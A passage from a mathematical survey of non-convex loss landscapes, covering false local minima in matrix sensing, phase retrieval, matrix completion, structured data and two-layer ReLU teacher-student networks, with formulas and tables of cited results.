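*Escaping Local Minima Provably in Non-convex Matrix Sensing* solves the condition for r instead, which gives r > r*(κ − 1)²/4. The 2026 paper attributes this form to earlier work by Zhang. For δ = 0.8, κ is 9, so r would have to exceed 16r*. This calculation assumes that δ stays the same as r grows, but restricted isometry has to hold at rank r + r*, and δ cannot decrease as that rank grows.

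A variant of the 2 × 2 construction makes this concrete. Let the signal have rank one, and let the weak direction G combine the signal with four other components instead of one. Set κ = 6 for matrices of high rank. An error of rank 2 can contain the signal and only one of the four other components, so it overlaps with G only partly and the measurements still register it fairly well. An error of rank 5 can match G completely. The formulas of McRae and Zhang then give:

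| Columns r | κ at rank r + 1 | Limit 1 + 2√r | Landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 3 | trivial |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.83 | trivial |
| 3 | 3.69 | 4.46 | trivial |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | has a false minimum |
| 5 | 6 | 5.47 | no guarantee |
| 6 | 6 | 5.90 | no guarantee |
| 7 or more | 6 | 6.29 or more | trivial |

More generally, they prove that δ at rank 2r* can be arbitrarily small while a false minimum exists for some larger r.

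Gaussian measurements can show the same pattern. McRae and Zhang took d₁ = 50, d₂ = 51, r* = 2 and n = 475, with no noise, and ran a second-order optimiser from random starts for different values of r. They averaged the final error over 50 random draws of the measurements. The landscape was benign at r = 2, spurious minima appeared at slightly larger r, and they disappeared as r increased further.

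The experiment covers one matrix size and one sample count, and success from random starts cannot rule out rare false minima at r = 2. No theorem explains why the false minima return at intermediate r, since κ is far above the limit. The good behaviour at large r is less surprising. Once r reaches 50, the smaller dimension of the matrix, the factored problem has no false minima because it is equivalent to a convex one. According to McRae and Zhang, an earlier theorem also guarantees a benign landscape for r above about √(2n), here 30, if one adds a small random linear term to the risk.

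The convex problem minimises the same error over all d₁ × d₂ matrices, with a penalty proportional to the nuclear norm. Convex methods of this kind succeed if δ at rank 2r* is below 1/√2, or about 0.71. For δ between 0.5 and 0.71, they recover the signal, but the factored problem with r = r* can have a false minimum. Extra columns rule out false minima in this range only if δ grows slowly with the rank. For example, r = 6r* is enough if δ is still below 0.71 at rank 7r*.

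Gradient descent can avoid false minima at large r. If it starts from very small random values and stops after a suitable number of steps, existing guarantees require restricted isometry only at ranks comparable to r*, however many columns the model has. These guarantees can hold even when false minima exist, but they require a much smaller δ than the landscape theorem does.

With noise, extra columns also increase the bound on the estimation error. Without a penalty, the bound grows like √(r + r*), because the extra columns fit the noise. Adding λ(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²)/2 to the risk, with λ matched to the noise level, makes the bound independent of r and of the same order as the best possible error.

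### Phase retrieval: columns in place of samples

Phase retrieval does not satisfy restricted isometry when the number of samples n is a constant multiple of the dimension d. A counterexample is the matrix x₁x₁ᵀ, built from the first measurement vector and scaled to Frobenius norm 1. Its first measurement is ‖x₁‖², which is about d, so its average squared measurement is at least about d²/n. For d = 1,000 and n = 5,000 this is 200, compared with about 3 for a typical rank-one matrix of the same norm. Removing this difference takes on the order of d² samples.

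McRae avoids this problem because the proof needs only the lower bound in restricted isometry to hold for all matrices, meaning that the measurements never make an error look much smaller than it is. They may make errors look larger, as they do for x₁x₁ᵀ. The proof needs an upper bound only for the signal itself.

Let the fit be XXᵀ, where X has r columns. At every critical point without a direction of negative curvature, exact labels y_i satisfy

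(1/n) Σᵢ (‖Xᵀx_i‖² − y_i)² ≤ (2/(r + 2)) · Λ · ‖θ₀ − Xw‖² for every vector w,

where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the average of y_i x_i x_iᵀ. The left-hand side is the training error. The factor 2/(r + 2) shrinks as one adds columns, because each column provides another direction in which the risk could decrease.

This is the eigenvalue that grows like (log d)/α and limits the single-column proof to d log d samples. Extra columns can offset the growth, and McRae proves that the landscape is trivial with high probability if α is above a constant and

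r ≥ c(1 + (log d)/α)

for another constant c. With n of order d log d, a constant number of columns is enough. With n of order d, one needs about log d columns, so going from a thousand to a million unknowns at most doubles r.

Matrix sensing offers no such guarantee for large r because a high-rank error can have almost no effect on its measurements. Positivity prevents this in phase retrieval. The error XXᵀ − θ₀θ₀ᵀ is the sum of a low-rank part and a part whose eigenvalues are all non-negative. Every measurement of the second part is a sum of squares, so the measurements cannot cancel one another, and their average is close to the sum of its eigenvalues. The lower limit therefore holds for any number of columns.

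In McRae's simulations with d = 50 and few samples per unknown, a model with three columns recovered the signal in all 100 trials, while models with one or two columns failed on some of the same datasets. Extra columns helped more for real numbers than for complex ones. Three is less than log d, which is about 3.9, but simulations at a single small d cannot show how the required number of columns grows with d.

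The theorem also covers non-Gaussian measurement vectors with independent entries, including random signs if no single entry dominates the signal. For measurements through random masks, Cai, Jin and colleagues apply the same framework and need on the order of log⁵(2N) columns, where N is the size of the problem. This expression is already about 25,000 for N = 1,000, so the guarantee is informative only for very large problems.

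### Matrix completion

In matrix completion, each measurement reveals a single entry, as when a film service knows only the ratings its users have given. Suppose we see each entry with probability p and divide the squared measurements by p so that their sum is correct on average. A matrix with a single non-zero entry has rank one, and its measured squared length is either 0 or 1/p times the true value, which is 20 times when p = 0.05. Restricted isometry therefore fails at every rank, however large the matrix.

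Some matrices cannot be recovered from a sample of their entries. If M* is zero outside a small block, for example, the observed entries are probably all zero. The usual remedy is to assume incoherence, meaning that no row or column of the factors of M* is much longer than average. M* is then spread over many entries, so a random sample of entries gives a good estimate of its Frobenius norm.

This assumption concerns only the signal, and a bad critical point could still have a few very long rows. Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, add a penalty for symmetric matrices M* = ZZᵀ that starts when a row of X becomes longer than some length a:

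½ Σ (M*_ij − X_i·X_j)² + λ Σ_i max(‖X_i‖ − a, 0)⁴,

where the first sum runs over the observed entries and X_i is row i of X. At a critical point the two terms balance. The data can pull the longest row outwards with a force at most proportional to its length, while the penalty pushes it back with a force that grows like the cube of its length. No critical point can therefore have very long rows. Among the matrices that remain, sampled sums are close to p times the full sums, and the proof for the fully observed matrix carries over. The penalty is zero at the signal, so it does not shift the solution.

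Their theorem requires p to be at least of order r⁶ log²D / D for a D × D matrix, treating the incoherence of Z and the ratio of its largest to smallest singular value as constants. This was the first proof that completion has a trivial landscape. Later work reduced the power of r.

| Result | Required p, up to logarithms | Samples per parameter at r = 10, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
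| Ge, Lee and Ma, 2016 | r⁶/D | 100,000 |
| Ge, Jin and Zheng, 2017 | r⁴/D | 1,000 |
| Chen and Li, 2017 | r²/D | 10 |

The last two rows follow the comparison in *Model-free Nonconvex Matrix Completion* (Chen and Li, 2017), which also drops the assumption that M* has low rank. For any matrix with non-negative eigenvalues and p at least a constant times (log D)/D, the paper bounds the distance between any local minimum and the best rank-r approximation. The bound is useful when the leading eigenvalues are large and the rest of the matrix is small.

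Algorithms with a good starting point need fewer samples. Cai, Lu and You (2026), in *Near-Optimal Nonconvex Matrix Completion*, build a starting matrix in stages, correcting the largest components first, and then run gradient descent over matrices of rank r. This procedure needs on the order of Dr log²D entries, if one again treats the other properties of M* as constants, so the number of samples per parameter does not grow with the rank. Their result guarantees that the procedure succeeds but does not show whether the landscape is trivial at that sample size.

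One logarithm in these results is unavoidable, although a different loss removes the one in phase retrieval. If each row has c observed entries on average, the chance that a given row has none is about e^(−c). With a million rows and c = 10, about 45 rows are empty, and no method can recover them. The number of samples per row must therefore grow at least as fast as log D for the data to determine M*.

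## Correlated and structured data

Most of the constants so far, such as 5 for robust regression and 7.49 for phase retrieval, are for feature vectors with independent standard Gaussian entries. Real features are usually correlated. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness. Correlation between Gaussian features doesn't change the number of local minima as long as the parameters are neither restricted nor penalised.

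### Removing correlation by a change of variables

In this section, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. It is invertible as long as no feature is an exact combination of the others. A correlated Gaussian vector x then equals Σ^(1/2)z, where z has independent standard Gaussian entries and Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. The prediction becomes

θ·x = (Σ^(1/2)θ)·z.

If the loss depends on θ only through θ·x, the risk at θ equals the risk at θ′ = Σ^(1/2)θ in a problem with independent features and signal Σ^(1/2)θ₀. The map from θ to θ′ is continuous in both directions, so local minima correspond to local minima. At a critical point the Hessian is Σ^(1/2)H′Σ^(1/2), where H′ is the Hessian in the new variables. It has the same number of negative eigenvalues as H′, so saddles keep their index. Asgari and colleagues use this substitution to reduce their count to the case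 of independent features. Montanari and Saeed's theorem covers any covariance whose largest and smallest eigenvalues have a bounded ratio.

The conjectured threshold for robust regression depends on the noise but not on the signal, so correlation does not change it. In phase retrieval, a longer signal only rescales the landscape, so the results for the quartic loss and for the quotient loss (u² − w²)²/w² also hold for correlated features. This argument does not apply to the other two quotient losses because they contain ‖θ‖², which is not a function of θ·x. For the linear classifier, the length of the signal matters. A signal of length 1 in a direction where the features have variance 9 gives the same minima as a signal of length 3 with independent features, and length 3 was the harder case in the simulations of Mei and colleagues.

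Gradient descent is not invariant in this way. In the new variables, its step is θ′ → θ′ − hΣ∇R′(θ′), where R′ is the risk as a function of θ′. The factor Σ makes it move further in directions where the features vary strongly and hardly at all where they vary little, so it can end in a different minimum. The sample ratios at which gradient descent starts to succeed may therefore change with the covariance, even though the set of minima does not.

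### What a norm constraint changes

Many calculations, including the one that gives 7.49, restrict θ to the unit sphere. In the new variables, the sphere becomes the ellipsoid θ′ᵀΣ⁻¹θ′ = 1, so the problem is no longer equivalent to one with independent features on a sphere.

Phase retrieval with two unknowns and unlimited data shows the effect. Let the two features be independent Gaussians with variances 1 and b. (Rotating the axes would turn the unequal variances into correlation without changing the landscape.) The signal is (1, 1)/√2, and the guess is θ = (cos t, sin t), so the signal is at t = 45°. With s = sin 2t, the population risk of the quartic loss on this circle is

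R = ¼(1 − s)[2b + ¾(1 − b)²(1 + s)].

The risk is zero at the signal and its negative, where s = 1. The signal's mirror image, at t = −45°, has s = −1 and risk b. The risk increases on both sides of the mirror image if 3(1 − b)² > 4b, that is, when b is below 1/3 or above 3. The mirror image and its negative are then false minima.

| Variance b of the second feature | Risk at the mirror image | Highest risk on the circle | Random starts that end in a false minimum |
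|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.303 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 | almost 50% |

If the second feature is weak, changing the sign of its coefficient hardly affects the labels, so this mirror image of the signal fits almost as well as the signal. Without the constraint, one could move from the mirror image to the signal by raising the second coefficient from −0.71 to 0.71 with the first fixed. On the circle, the first coefficient must grow to 1 along the way, which makes the predictions too large. These false minima are in the population risk, so no amount of data removes them. Dropping the constraint makes the population landscape trivial for every b > 0.

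A ridge penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² becomes (λ/2)θ′ᵀΣ⁻¹θ′. In the two-dimensional example, its curvature is λ along the first feature and λ/b along the second, so with b = 0.1 it is ten times as strong along the second, weaker feature. If λ/b exceeds the magnitude of the most negative curvature of the rest of the risk in that direction, no two minima can differ in that direction alone, so correlation can also simplify the landscape. Asgari and colleagues assume Σ = I whenever the risk includes a penalty, as do Montanari and Saeed.

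### Counting critical points on the sphere

*Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models: Discrimination between Structured Data* (Tsironis and Moustakas, 2025) calculates the expected number of critical points on the unit sphere when the features are correlated Gaussians. It extends the Kac–Rice calculation of Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli to a general covariance matrix with bounded eigenvalues, a few of which may lie outside the bulk.

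Their simplest model is a perceptron, a single artificial neuron, without a signal. The risk is the average of σ(u_i) over the samples, where u_i = θ·x_i and σ is a smooth function. Two numbers describe how a guess θ lies relative to the covariance: ρ = θᵀΣθ, which is the variance of its predictions, and τ = θᵀΣ⁻¹θ. The annealed complexity at a given value of the risk is the largest value of

½(1 + log α) − ½L − I(ρ, τ) − ½ log G − αT²(ρτ − 1)/(2ρG) + D − αH

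over ρ, τ and the distribution of the predictions. G is the average of σ′(u)², T is the average of uσ′(u), and L is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues of Σ. As before, D is the average of log|eigenvalue| for the Hessian, and H is the relative entropy of the predictions. With independent features, ρ and τ are both 1, and the terms with L, I and ρτ − 1 vanish.

I(ρ, τ) measures how rare guesses with these values are on the sphere. Suppose half of the directions have variance 1.5 and the other half 0.5, and a share p of a guess's squared length lies in the higher-variance half. Then ρ = 0.5 + p and τ = 2 − 4p/3, and the fraction of the sphere with this share is about (4p(1 − p))^(d/4). For d = 1,000 and p = 0.75, this is about 10⁻³¹.

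The term with ρτ − 1 comes from the gradient. Moving along the sphere changes the variance of the predictions, so the risk has a systematic slope that the sampling noise must cancel at a critical point. This slope is zero where θ is an eigenvector of Σ. At those points ρτ = 1, and elsewhere it is larger. In the example, ρτ − 1 is 0.33 for a typical guess with p = 0.5 and 0.12 for p = 0.9. The penalty on critical points is therefore smaller near the eigenvectors, but fewer guesses lie there.

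The covariance also changes the Hessian. Each sample still has the weight σ″(u_i), but the covariance now multiplies the sample vectors, so the Hessian's spectrum follows from two coupled equations instead of one.

In the version with a signal, the loss is the squared difference between σ(θ·x) and σ(θ₀·x). The overlap with the signal then splits into two quantities, θ·θ₀ and θᵀΣθ₀. The second determines how strongly the predictions correlate with those of the signal. The count depends on both, as well as on ρ and τ.

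The third model has two datasets with different covariances. The perceptron is trained to output 0 on one and 1 on the other, a simplified version of how a discriminator in a generative adversarial network learns to tell real data from generated data. The Hessian is a difference of two random matrices, one for each dataset. Tsironis and Moustakas point out that the perceptron cannot do this task well because its output depends on only one projection of the data. They study it to learn how competition affects the landscape.

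If the parameters were not constrained to the sphere, a change of variables would remove the covariance from the first two models but not from the third, where two groups of data have different covariances. For example, if the covariances are diag(1, 4) and diag(4, 1), rescaling the parameters to make the first the identity turns the second into diag(4, ¼).

The formulas depend on the unproved hypothesis that the logarithm of the Hessian's average determinant equals the average logarithm of the determinant up to a bounded error, and that its eigenvalues are almost never close enough to zero to affect the result. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli made a similar assumption for independent features.

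Tsironis and Moustakas do not evaluate their formulas for any non-quadratic loss and leave the numerical work for later, so they do not establish whether correlation raises or lowers the complexity. They check only the quadratic case σ(u) = u²/2, for which the formula correctly gives zero complexity. This case has 2d critical points whatever Σ is, so it does not show the effect of structure.

The calculation also counts saddles together with minima. Tsironis and Moustakas expect minima to dominate at low risk and saddles with many descent directions at high risk. They suggest that gradient descent slows at the risk value where the bulk of the Hessian's eigenvalues becomes non-negative. The value of ρ at that risk would determine the test error, since the average of σ(u) on new data depends only on ρ.

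### Coded diffraction patterns

In imaging, the structure often comes from the equipment. To obtain a coded diffraction pattern, one places a mask next to the object, illuminates both and records the intensity of the diffracted light. The mask multiplies each of the N entries of the unknown signal by a known random number, and the detector records the squared magnitudes of the product's Fourier transform. Each mask gives N measurements, which depend on one another because they share the mask. M masks give n = MN measurements of N complex unknowns, so the sample ratio α equals M.

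A common random mask blocks each entry with probability ½ and otherwise multiplies it by √2, −√2, i√2 or −i√2. With M masks, an entry is never measured if every mask blocks it, which happens with probability 2^(−M). For N = 1,000 entries and 10 masks, about one entry is missed on average. The number of masks must therefore grow like log N, much as matrix completion needs more samples per row when there are more rows. With Gaussian measurements, every measurement involves every entry, and a constant ratio of measurements to entries is enough to determine the signal.

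Cai, Jin and colleagues prove that on the order of log N masks are also enough for a trivial landscape if the quartic loss is minimised over matrices with N rows and r columns instead of vectors, where r is at least a constant times log⁵(2N). With high probability, every critical point without a direction of negative curvature then recovers the signal. The result assumes exact labels and a signal chosen independently of the masks. They describe it as the first guarantee of a trivial landscape for coded diffraction patterns.

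The proof uses McRae's training-error inequality for phase retrieval with extra columns. It requires a number of columns proportional to Λ/c, where Λ is the same largest eigenvalue as in McRae's proof and c is the smallest possible ratio of the average squared measurement of an error to the squared size of the error. For masks, Λ is at most of order log N, because no label of a fixed signal is likely to be larger than that, but c is hard to bound.

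Cai, Jin and colleagues, like McRae, split the error into a low-rank part and a part without negative eigenvalues. A few measurements of the second part can be extremely large and cancel those of the low-rank part. The proof discards the largest ones, about N/log⁴N of them, and shows that the rest still determine the low-rank part. This requires a single bound on how much any small set of measurements can contribute. The usual argument for such a bound fails because measurements from the same mask are not independent, and the replacement argument loses logarithmic factors. The resulting c is of order 1/log⁴N.

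| Measurements | Samples per unknown | Columns | Trivial landscape proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | order log d | 1 | Cai and colleagues |
| Gaussian | constant | order log d | McRae |
| Random masks | order log N | order log⁵ N | Cai, Jin and colleagues |

Even if the unspecified constant in front of log⁵(2N) were 1, the theorem would require more than N columns for every N between a few and about 500,000. There are no false minima with N columns anyway, so the theorem is informative only for very large signals, such as images with a million pixels. Cai, Jin and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic factors are necessary and whether the landscape is already trivial with one column. The theorem also does not bound the number of steps an algorithm needs.

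### Features that are not Gaussian

Changing variables removes the covariance but leaves the other properties of the distribution, which in phase retrieval can determine whether recovery is possible. If the features are random signs and the signal has a single non-zero entry equal to 1, every label is 1, so the labels don't reveal which entry is non-zero. Guarantees for such features therefore need an extra condition, for example that no entry of the signal dominates. One convex recovery guarantee that Cai, Jin and colleagues cite covers complex features whose entries are 1, −1, i or −i with equal probability, but only if the signal's largest entry is at most 1/81 of its Euclidean norm, which requires at least 6,561 non-zero entries.

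Universality theorems state when non-Gaussian data give the same results as Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. *Universality of empirical risk minimization* (2022) finds excellent agreement between the two in training and test error in simulations, including non-convex fits. It attributes this to the minimiser lying in a set of parameters for which the predictions are nearly Gaussian, as happens when a prediction adds up many small contributions.

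Other local minima can lie outside this set. The false minima that a random-sign feature causes in robust regression with one parameter also appear with d parameters when the features are independent random signs, which have the same mean and covariance as standard Gaussians. Changing one coordinate of the signal by 3.5, the size of an outlier, gives a θ that fits about 1% of the samples exactly. All others lie on the flat part of Tukey's loss, as with one parameter.

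A small change to θ from this point leaves the loss on the flat samples unchanged and cannot lower the loss on the others, which is already zero. The point is therefore a local minimum for any number of samples. Each coordinate has two such points, so there are 2d in all. With Gaussian features, enough samples per parameter remove any minima at this distance. False minima can therefore persist under one feature distribution and disappear under another with the same covariance. Mei and colleagues' theorem allows both kinds of features, but its noise condition rules out this example.

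Any universality theorem for local minima would therefore need to restrict the parameters or the noise, and no such theorem seems to exist yet. Asgari and colleagues call the extension to non-Gaussian features an important open direction. They expect some properties to be universal, including the typical statistics of the minima under rate trivialization. The extension is difficult because the Kac–Rice formula requires the density of the gradient, which has no explicit expression for non-Gaussian features.

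Universality can fail even for convex losses, where there is only one minimum. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) uses a heuristic extension of a Gaussian comparison theorem to derive the distribution of the fitted model's prediction on a new sample x. The prediction behaves like μ·x plus independent Gaussian noise, where μ is the average of the fitted parameters over datasets. If μ·x is far from Gaussian, so is the prediction. With the squared loss, the model still performs as it would on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance, but this stops being true as the loss moves away from the squared loss.

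*Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* (2025) proves that gradient descent from a random start in phase retrieval behaves similarly for Gaussian and many non-Gaussian features when n is much larger than d². Its experiments suggest that this may fail at smaller sample ratios n/d. The thresholds near n/d = 4 for gradient descent with smooth losses are far below the range the proof covers.

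Heavy-tailed features should greatly increase the number of samples needed to remove false minima from the quartic loss. In the rough calculation for a single large measurement, a false minimum appears when (θ₀·x)²‖x‖²/n exceeds 8 for some sample. Suppose each feature vector is a Gaussian vector multiplied by its own random factor, and the probability that the factor exceeds s falls like s⁻⁸. The largest of n factors is then of order n^(1/8). The expression contains the fourth power of this factor, so its largest value is of order d/√n, and n has to be of order d² instead of d log d. In this model, one can estimate each factor from the length of x, then divide x by the factor and the label by its square to restore a nearly Gaussian problem.

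If the features lie exactly in a k-dimensional subspace, the risk depends on only k combinations of the parameters, and the relevant ratio is n/k. If they lie only close to the subspace, Σ is still invertible, and for Gaussian features the number of minima is the same as for independent features at the ratio n/d, however little the features vary in the remaining directions. But in a direction where the features have a standard deviation of 0.01, the coefficients at a minimum are 100 times as large as in the equivalent problem with independent features. A ridge penalty is 10,000 times as strong in that direction after the change of variables to independent features, so penalised fits probably behave as if the number of parameters were closer to k than to d.

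There is little evidence from real data. Mei and colleagues' runs on gene-expression data converged to one another, but the data was a single set of 62 samples. Asgari and colleagues include experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, but the worked examples in their paper are convex, and a strictly convex risk has at most one minimum.

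## Two-layer neural networks: false minima in the infinite-data loss

Many of the proofs for smooth losses start from a population risk with a trivial landscape, which small ReLU networks often do not have.

### Teacher and student

A two-layer network passes an input x to several hidden neurons and adds up their outputs. A ReLU neuron with weight vector w outputs max(0, w·x). In the teacher–student setting, a fixed network with k neurons, the teacher, produces the labels, and a student network with m neurons is trained to match it. The signal consists of the teacher's weight vectors v₁, …, v_k. In this section d is the number of input features, so the student has md parameters. Its population risk is

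R = ½ E[(Σⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x) − Σᵢ max(0, vᵢ·x))²].

If m is at least k, the student can reach zero risk by copying the teacher. The order of the neurons does not matter, so for m = k there are k! such copies, all global minima.

For Gaussian inputs, one can calculate R exactly, because the average product of the outputs of two neurons with weight vectors w and v depends only on the lengths of w and v and the angle φ between them. This average equals ‖w‖‖v‖(sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ)/(2π).

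### Why more samples cannot help

Suppose the population risk R is at least g > 0 lower at some point than anywhere on a small sphere around it. As in robust regression, R then has a local minimum inside the sphere. With enough samples, the empirical risk Rₙ differs from R by less than g/2 throughout the enclosed ball, so Rₙ also has a local minimum there. If R is clearly positive in the ball, Rₙ is too, and the minimum is spurious because Rₙ is zero at the teacher. For a fixed network, the probability that this spurious minimum exists tends to 1 as n grows.

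This argument needs only the values of the risk, not its gradients or Hessians.

### The computer-assisted proof

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that R has such minima when the teacher's vectors are orthonormal. The proof covers students of the teacher's width for every k from 6 to 20, and students with one extra neuron for k = 8 and every k from 10 to 19.

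They ran gradient descent until the gradient almost vanished at a point with positive risk, then proved that a true minimum lies nearby. Let ε be an upper bound on the length of the gradient at the end point, λ the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian and B a bound on the third derivatives in the neighbourhood. At distance t from the end point, in any direction, the risk is higher than at the end point by at least

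t(λt/2 − Bt²/6 − ε).

This is positive once t is slightly larger than 2ε/λ, provided the term with B is still small. The loss at the end point is then lower than anywhere on the sphere of radius t around it, so there is a local minimum inside the sphere. To rule out rounding errors, Safran and Shamir bounded all these quantities using arithmetic with guaranteed precision. For six neurons, λ is at least 0.0047 and the minimum lies within about 10⁻⁷ of the end point.

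They used the same sphere argument to extend the result to other teachers. In high dimension, random Gaussian vectors are almost perpendicular and almost equally long, so replacing the original teacher's vectors with them changes the risk only slightly. The probability that a random teacher of these widths has false minima therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as d grows.

Gradient descent often ends in these minima. Safran and Shamir ran it 1,000 times from random starts for each pair of widths:

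| Teacher neurons k | Runs ending in a false minimum, m = k | Runs ending in a false minimum, m = k + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With two or more extra neurons, and at most 20 in total, they found none.

### One neuron pointing the wrong way

At the false minimum for k = 6, five student neurons each nearly match a different teacher neuron, with a component of 0.99 along that teacher's vector. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher vector v₁, with a component of −0.60 along it. The other five each have a component of 0.31 along v₁.

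The identity max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2 explains why this arrangement is stable. It splits a network into a linear part and a part built from absolute values. For Gaussian inputs the two parts are uncorrelated, and Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, use this to write the risk as

R = R_abs + ⅛ ‖Σⱼ wⱼ − Σᵢ vᵢ‖²,

where R_abs is the risk of the absolute-value part alone. A neuron pointing exactly the wrong way, with weights −v₁, has the correct absolute-value part. Its error is entirely in the linear part and raises the risk by ½. The other neurons can repair the linear part by leaning towards v₁. At the false minimum, the student's vectors add up to 0.94 along v₁, close to the correct value of 1, and the linear part contributes only about 0.0005 to the total risk of 0.025. The rest is the error that the leaning causes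 in the absolute-value part.

The student at this minimum still explains more than 97% of the variance in the labels, since always predicting the average label would give a risk of about 1.02.

### Extra neurons

*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) studies what happens to a false minimum when the student network gains a neuron. Splitting a neuron w into αw and (1 − α)w leaves the network's output unchanged, so the new point is still critical, but the two neurons can now move in opposite directions.

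The Hessian block for a single neuron is H′ + ½I, where ½I comes from the change in that neuron's own output. When the neuron is split into two copies that move in opposite directions, the changes in their outputs cancel to first order and only H′ matters. If H′ has a negative eigenvalue, moving the copies apart along its eigenvector lowers the loss, so the minimum becomes a saddle.

They prove that at least one neuron can be split in this way if the student has at most k neurons and their lengths add up to at most k. In the six-neuron example, the lengths add up to 5.98. Every minimum that gradient descent found for k between 6 and 100 met this condition, and splitting any of its neurons produced a saddle.

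When the student has as many neurons as the teacher (m = k), the risk is strongly convex around each copy of the teacher. When it has more (m > k), two student neurons can share a teacher neuron in any proportion, so the global minima form continuous families. There are then points with negative curvature arbitrarily close to any global minimum without zero neurons. The argument for linear classification therefore does not apply to wider students, because it relies on strong convexity near the signal.

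The splitting theorem covers only minima inherited from a narrower network. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* finds others that exist only in the wider one. It treats all flipped neurons as interchangeable, and likewise all the others. For m = k, at most 11 lengths and overlaps then describe a minimum, whatever the width and input dimension. The minima fall into families according to the number of flipped neurons, and each family has its own risk. For a teacher with 17 neurons, 10,000 random starts ended as follows:

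| Flipped neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global minimum) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

Other end points make up the rest of each column. One extra neuron removes the family with a single flipped neuron, but families with two or more flipped neurons remain. The exact shares are uncertain because the same work reports elsewhere that gradient descent reached the global minimum in 64% of runs with 18 neurons and 78% with 19.

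### A false minimum at every width

These results left open whether enough extra neurons always remove the false minima. Zimmermann and colleagues proved in October 2026 that they do not. Their teacher has two input features and three neurons of length 1, at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. A student with three neurons has a false minimum with these weights:

| Student neuron | Length | Angle | Teacher neurons it stands in for |
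|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.39 | 190° | those at 150° and 240° |
| B | 1.00 | 320° | the one at 0°, together with C |
| C | 0.60 | 65° | the one at 0°, together with B |

The teacher vectors at 150° and 240° add up to a vector of length 1.41 at 195°, which is close to neuron A. The risk is about 0.004, compared with 0.97 for a network that always outputs zero.

Replacing neuron C with any number of copies whose lengths add up to 0.60 leaves the point a local minimum. Spreading the copies to different angles around 65° raises the risk, because the function that determines how a neuron at each angle affects the risk is convex there. Students with more than three neurons therefore also have a false minimum, but it is flat, since the copies can exchange length without changing the output. The theorem of Safran and colleagues does not exclude this, because it assumes perpendicular teacher vectors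 and needs only one neuron whose splitting creates a saddle. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how often gradient descent ends in the new minimum.

They also prove that adding a linear term b·x with trainable b, called a skip connection, to the network removes it. This term can correct any error in the linear part, so the neurons have to match only the absolute-value part, for which a flipped neuron is as good as a correct one. If the teacher's output weights are positive, its vectors lie in a plane, and the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, then every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero risk. They found the proof with the help of AI and checked it in the proof assistant Lean. They conjecture that the vectors need not lie in a plane.

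Their result for finite samples is weaker. For any radius r, if the sample represents the Gaussian distribution accurately enough, no point with positive training loss has the lowest loss within distance r. Narrower false minima may still exist, as they do for the absolute-value loss in phase retrieval.

### Changing the objective

Another remedy is to keep the network and replace the squared loss. Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, allow the teacher's neurons to have positive output weights aᵢ. For vectors of length 1, they show that the population risk is, up to a constant, a sum over all orders s:

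Σ_s c_s² ‖Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ^⊗s − Σⱼ bⱼ wⱼ^⊗s‖².

Here bⱼ are the student's output weights, v^⊗s is the order-s tensor built from v, and c_s depends on the type of neuron. Training amounts to solving infinitely many tensor problems with the same unknown vectors. For ReLU neurons, the order-1 term is the linear part, and the other odd-order terms vanish.

Ge and colleagues then look for a combination of such terms without false minima. Their objective G is, up to constant factors,

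Σᵢ aᵢ Σ_{j≠l} (vᵢ·wⱼ)²(vᵢ·w_l)² − μ Σᵢ aᵢ Σⱼ (vᵢ·wⱼ)⁴ + λ Σⱼ (‖wⱼ‖² − 1)².

The sum over pairs is zero when no two student neurons overlap with the same teacher neuron. When the largest aᵢ is more than twice the smallest, this sum alone has false minima, often where a student neuron mixes a few teacher neurons. The term with μ removes them by pulling each student neuron toward a single teacher neuron. The last term keeps the lengths close to 1.

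G depends on the unknown teacher, but one can estimate G from labelled data. For Gaussian inputs and a certain degree-four polynomial h, the average of y·h(w·x) is proportional to Σᵢ aᵢ(vᵢ·w)⁴. Similar averages give the sum over pairs.

If the teacher's vectors are perpendicular and μ and λ are suitably chosen, every local minimum of G is global and matches the teacher up to order, signs and a small change in length, and all saddles are strict. With a number of samples polynomial in d and 1/e, any point where the estimated G has almost no slope and almost no negative curvature is within a distance of order e of such a solution. Ge and colleagues do not state the degree of the polynomial, so the theorem does not give a threshold. They extend the results to linearly independent teacher vectors.

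In their simulations with 50 features and 50 neurons, five runs on the ordinary squared loss all failed to find the teacher, while training on G found it. But each step on G used 262,144 new samples, about 100 per parameter, because the gradient estimates vary so much. A simpler objective that keeps only orders 2 and 4 needed 8,192 per step and also worked, though there is no proof that it does in general. Both objectives depend on the inputs being Gaussian.

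### More parameters than samples

A trivial landscape can also result from having very few samples relative to the number of parameters. Suppose that the output weights a are trainable, and write h(x_i) for the list of hidden outputs on sample i. At a critical point, the derivative with respect to a vanishes, which means that

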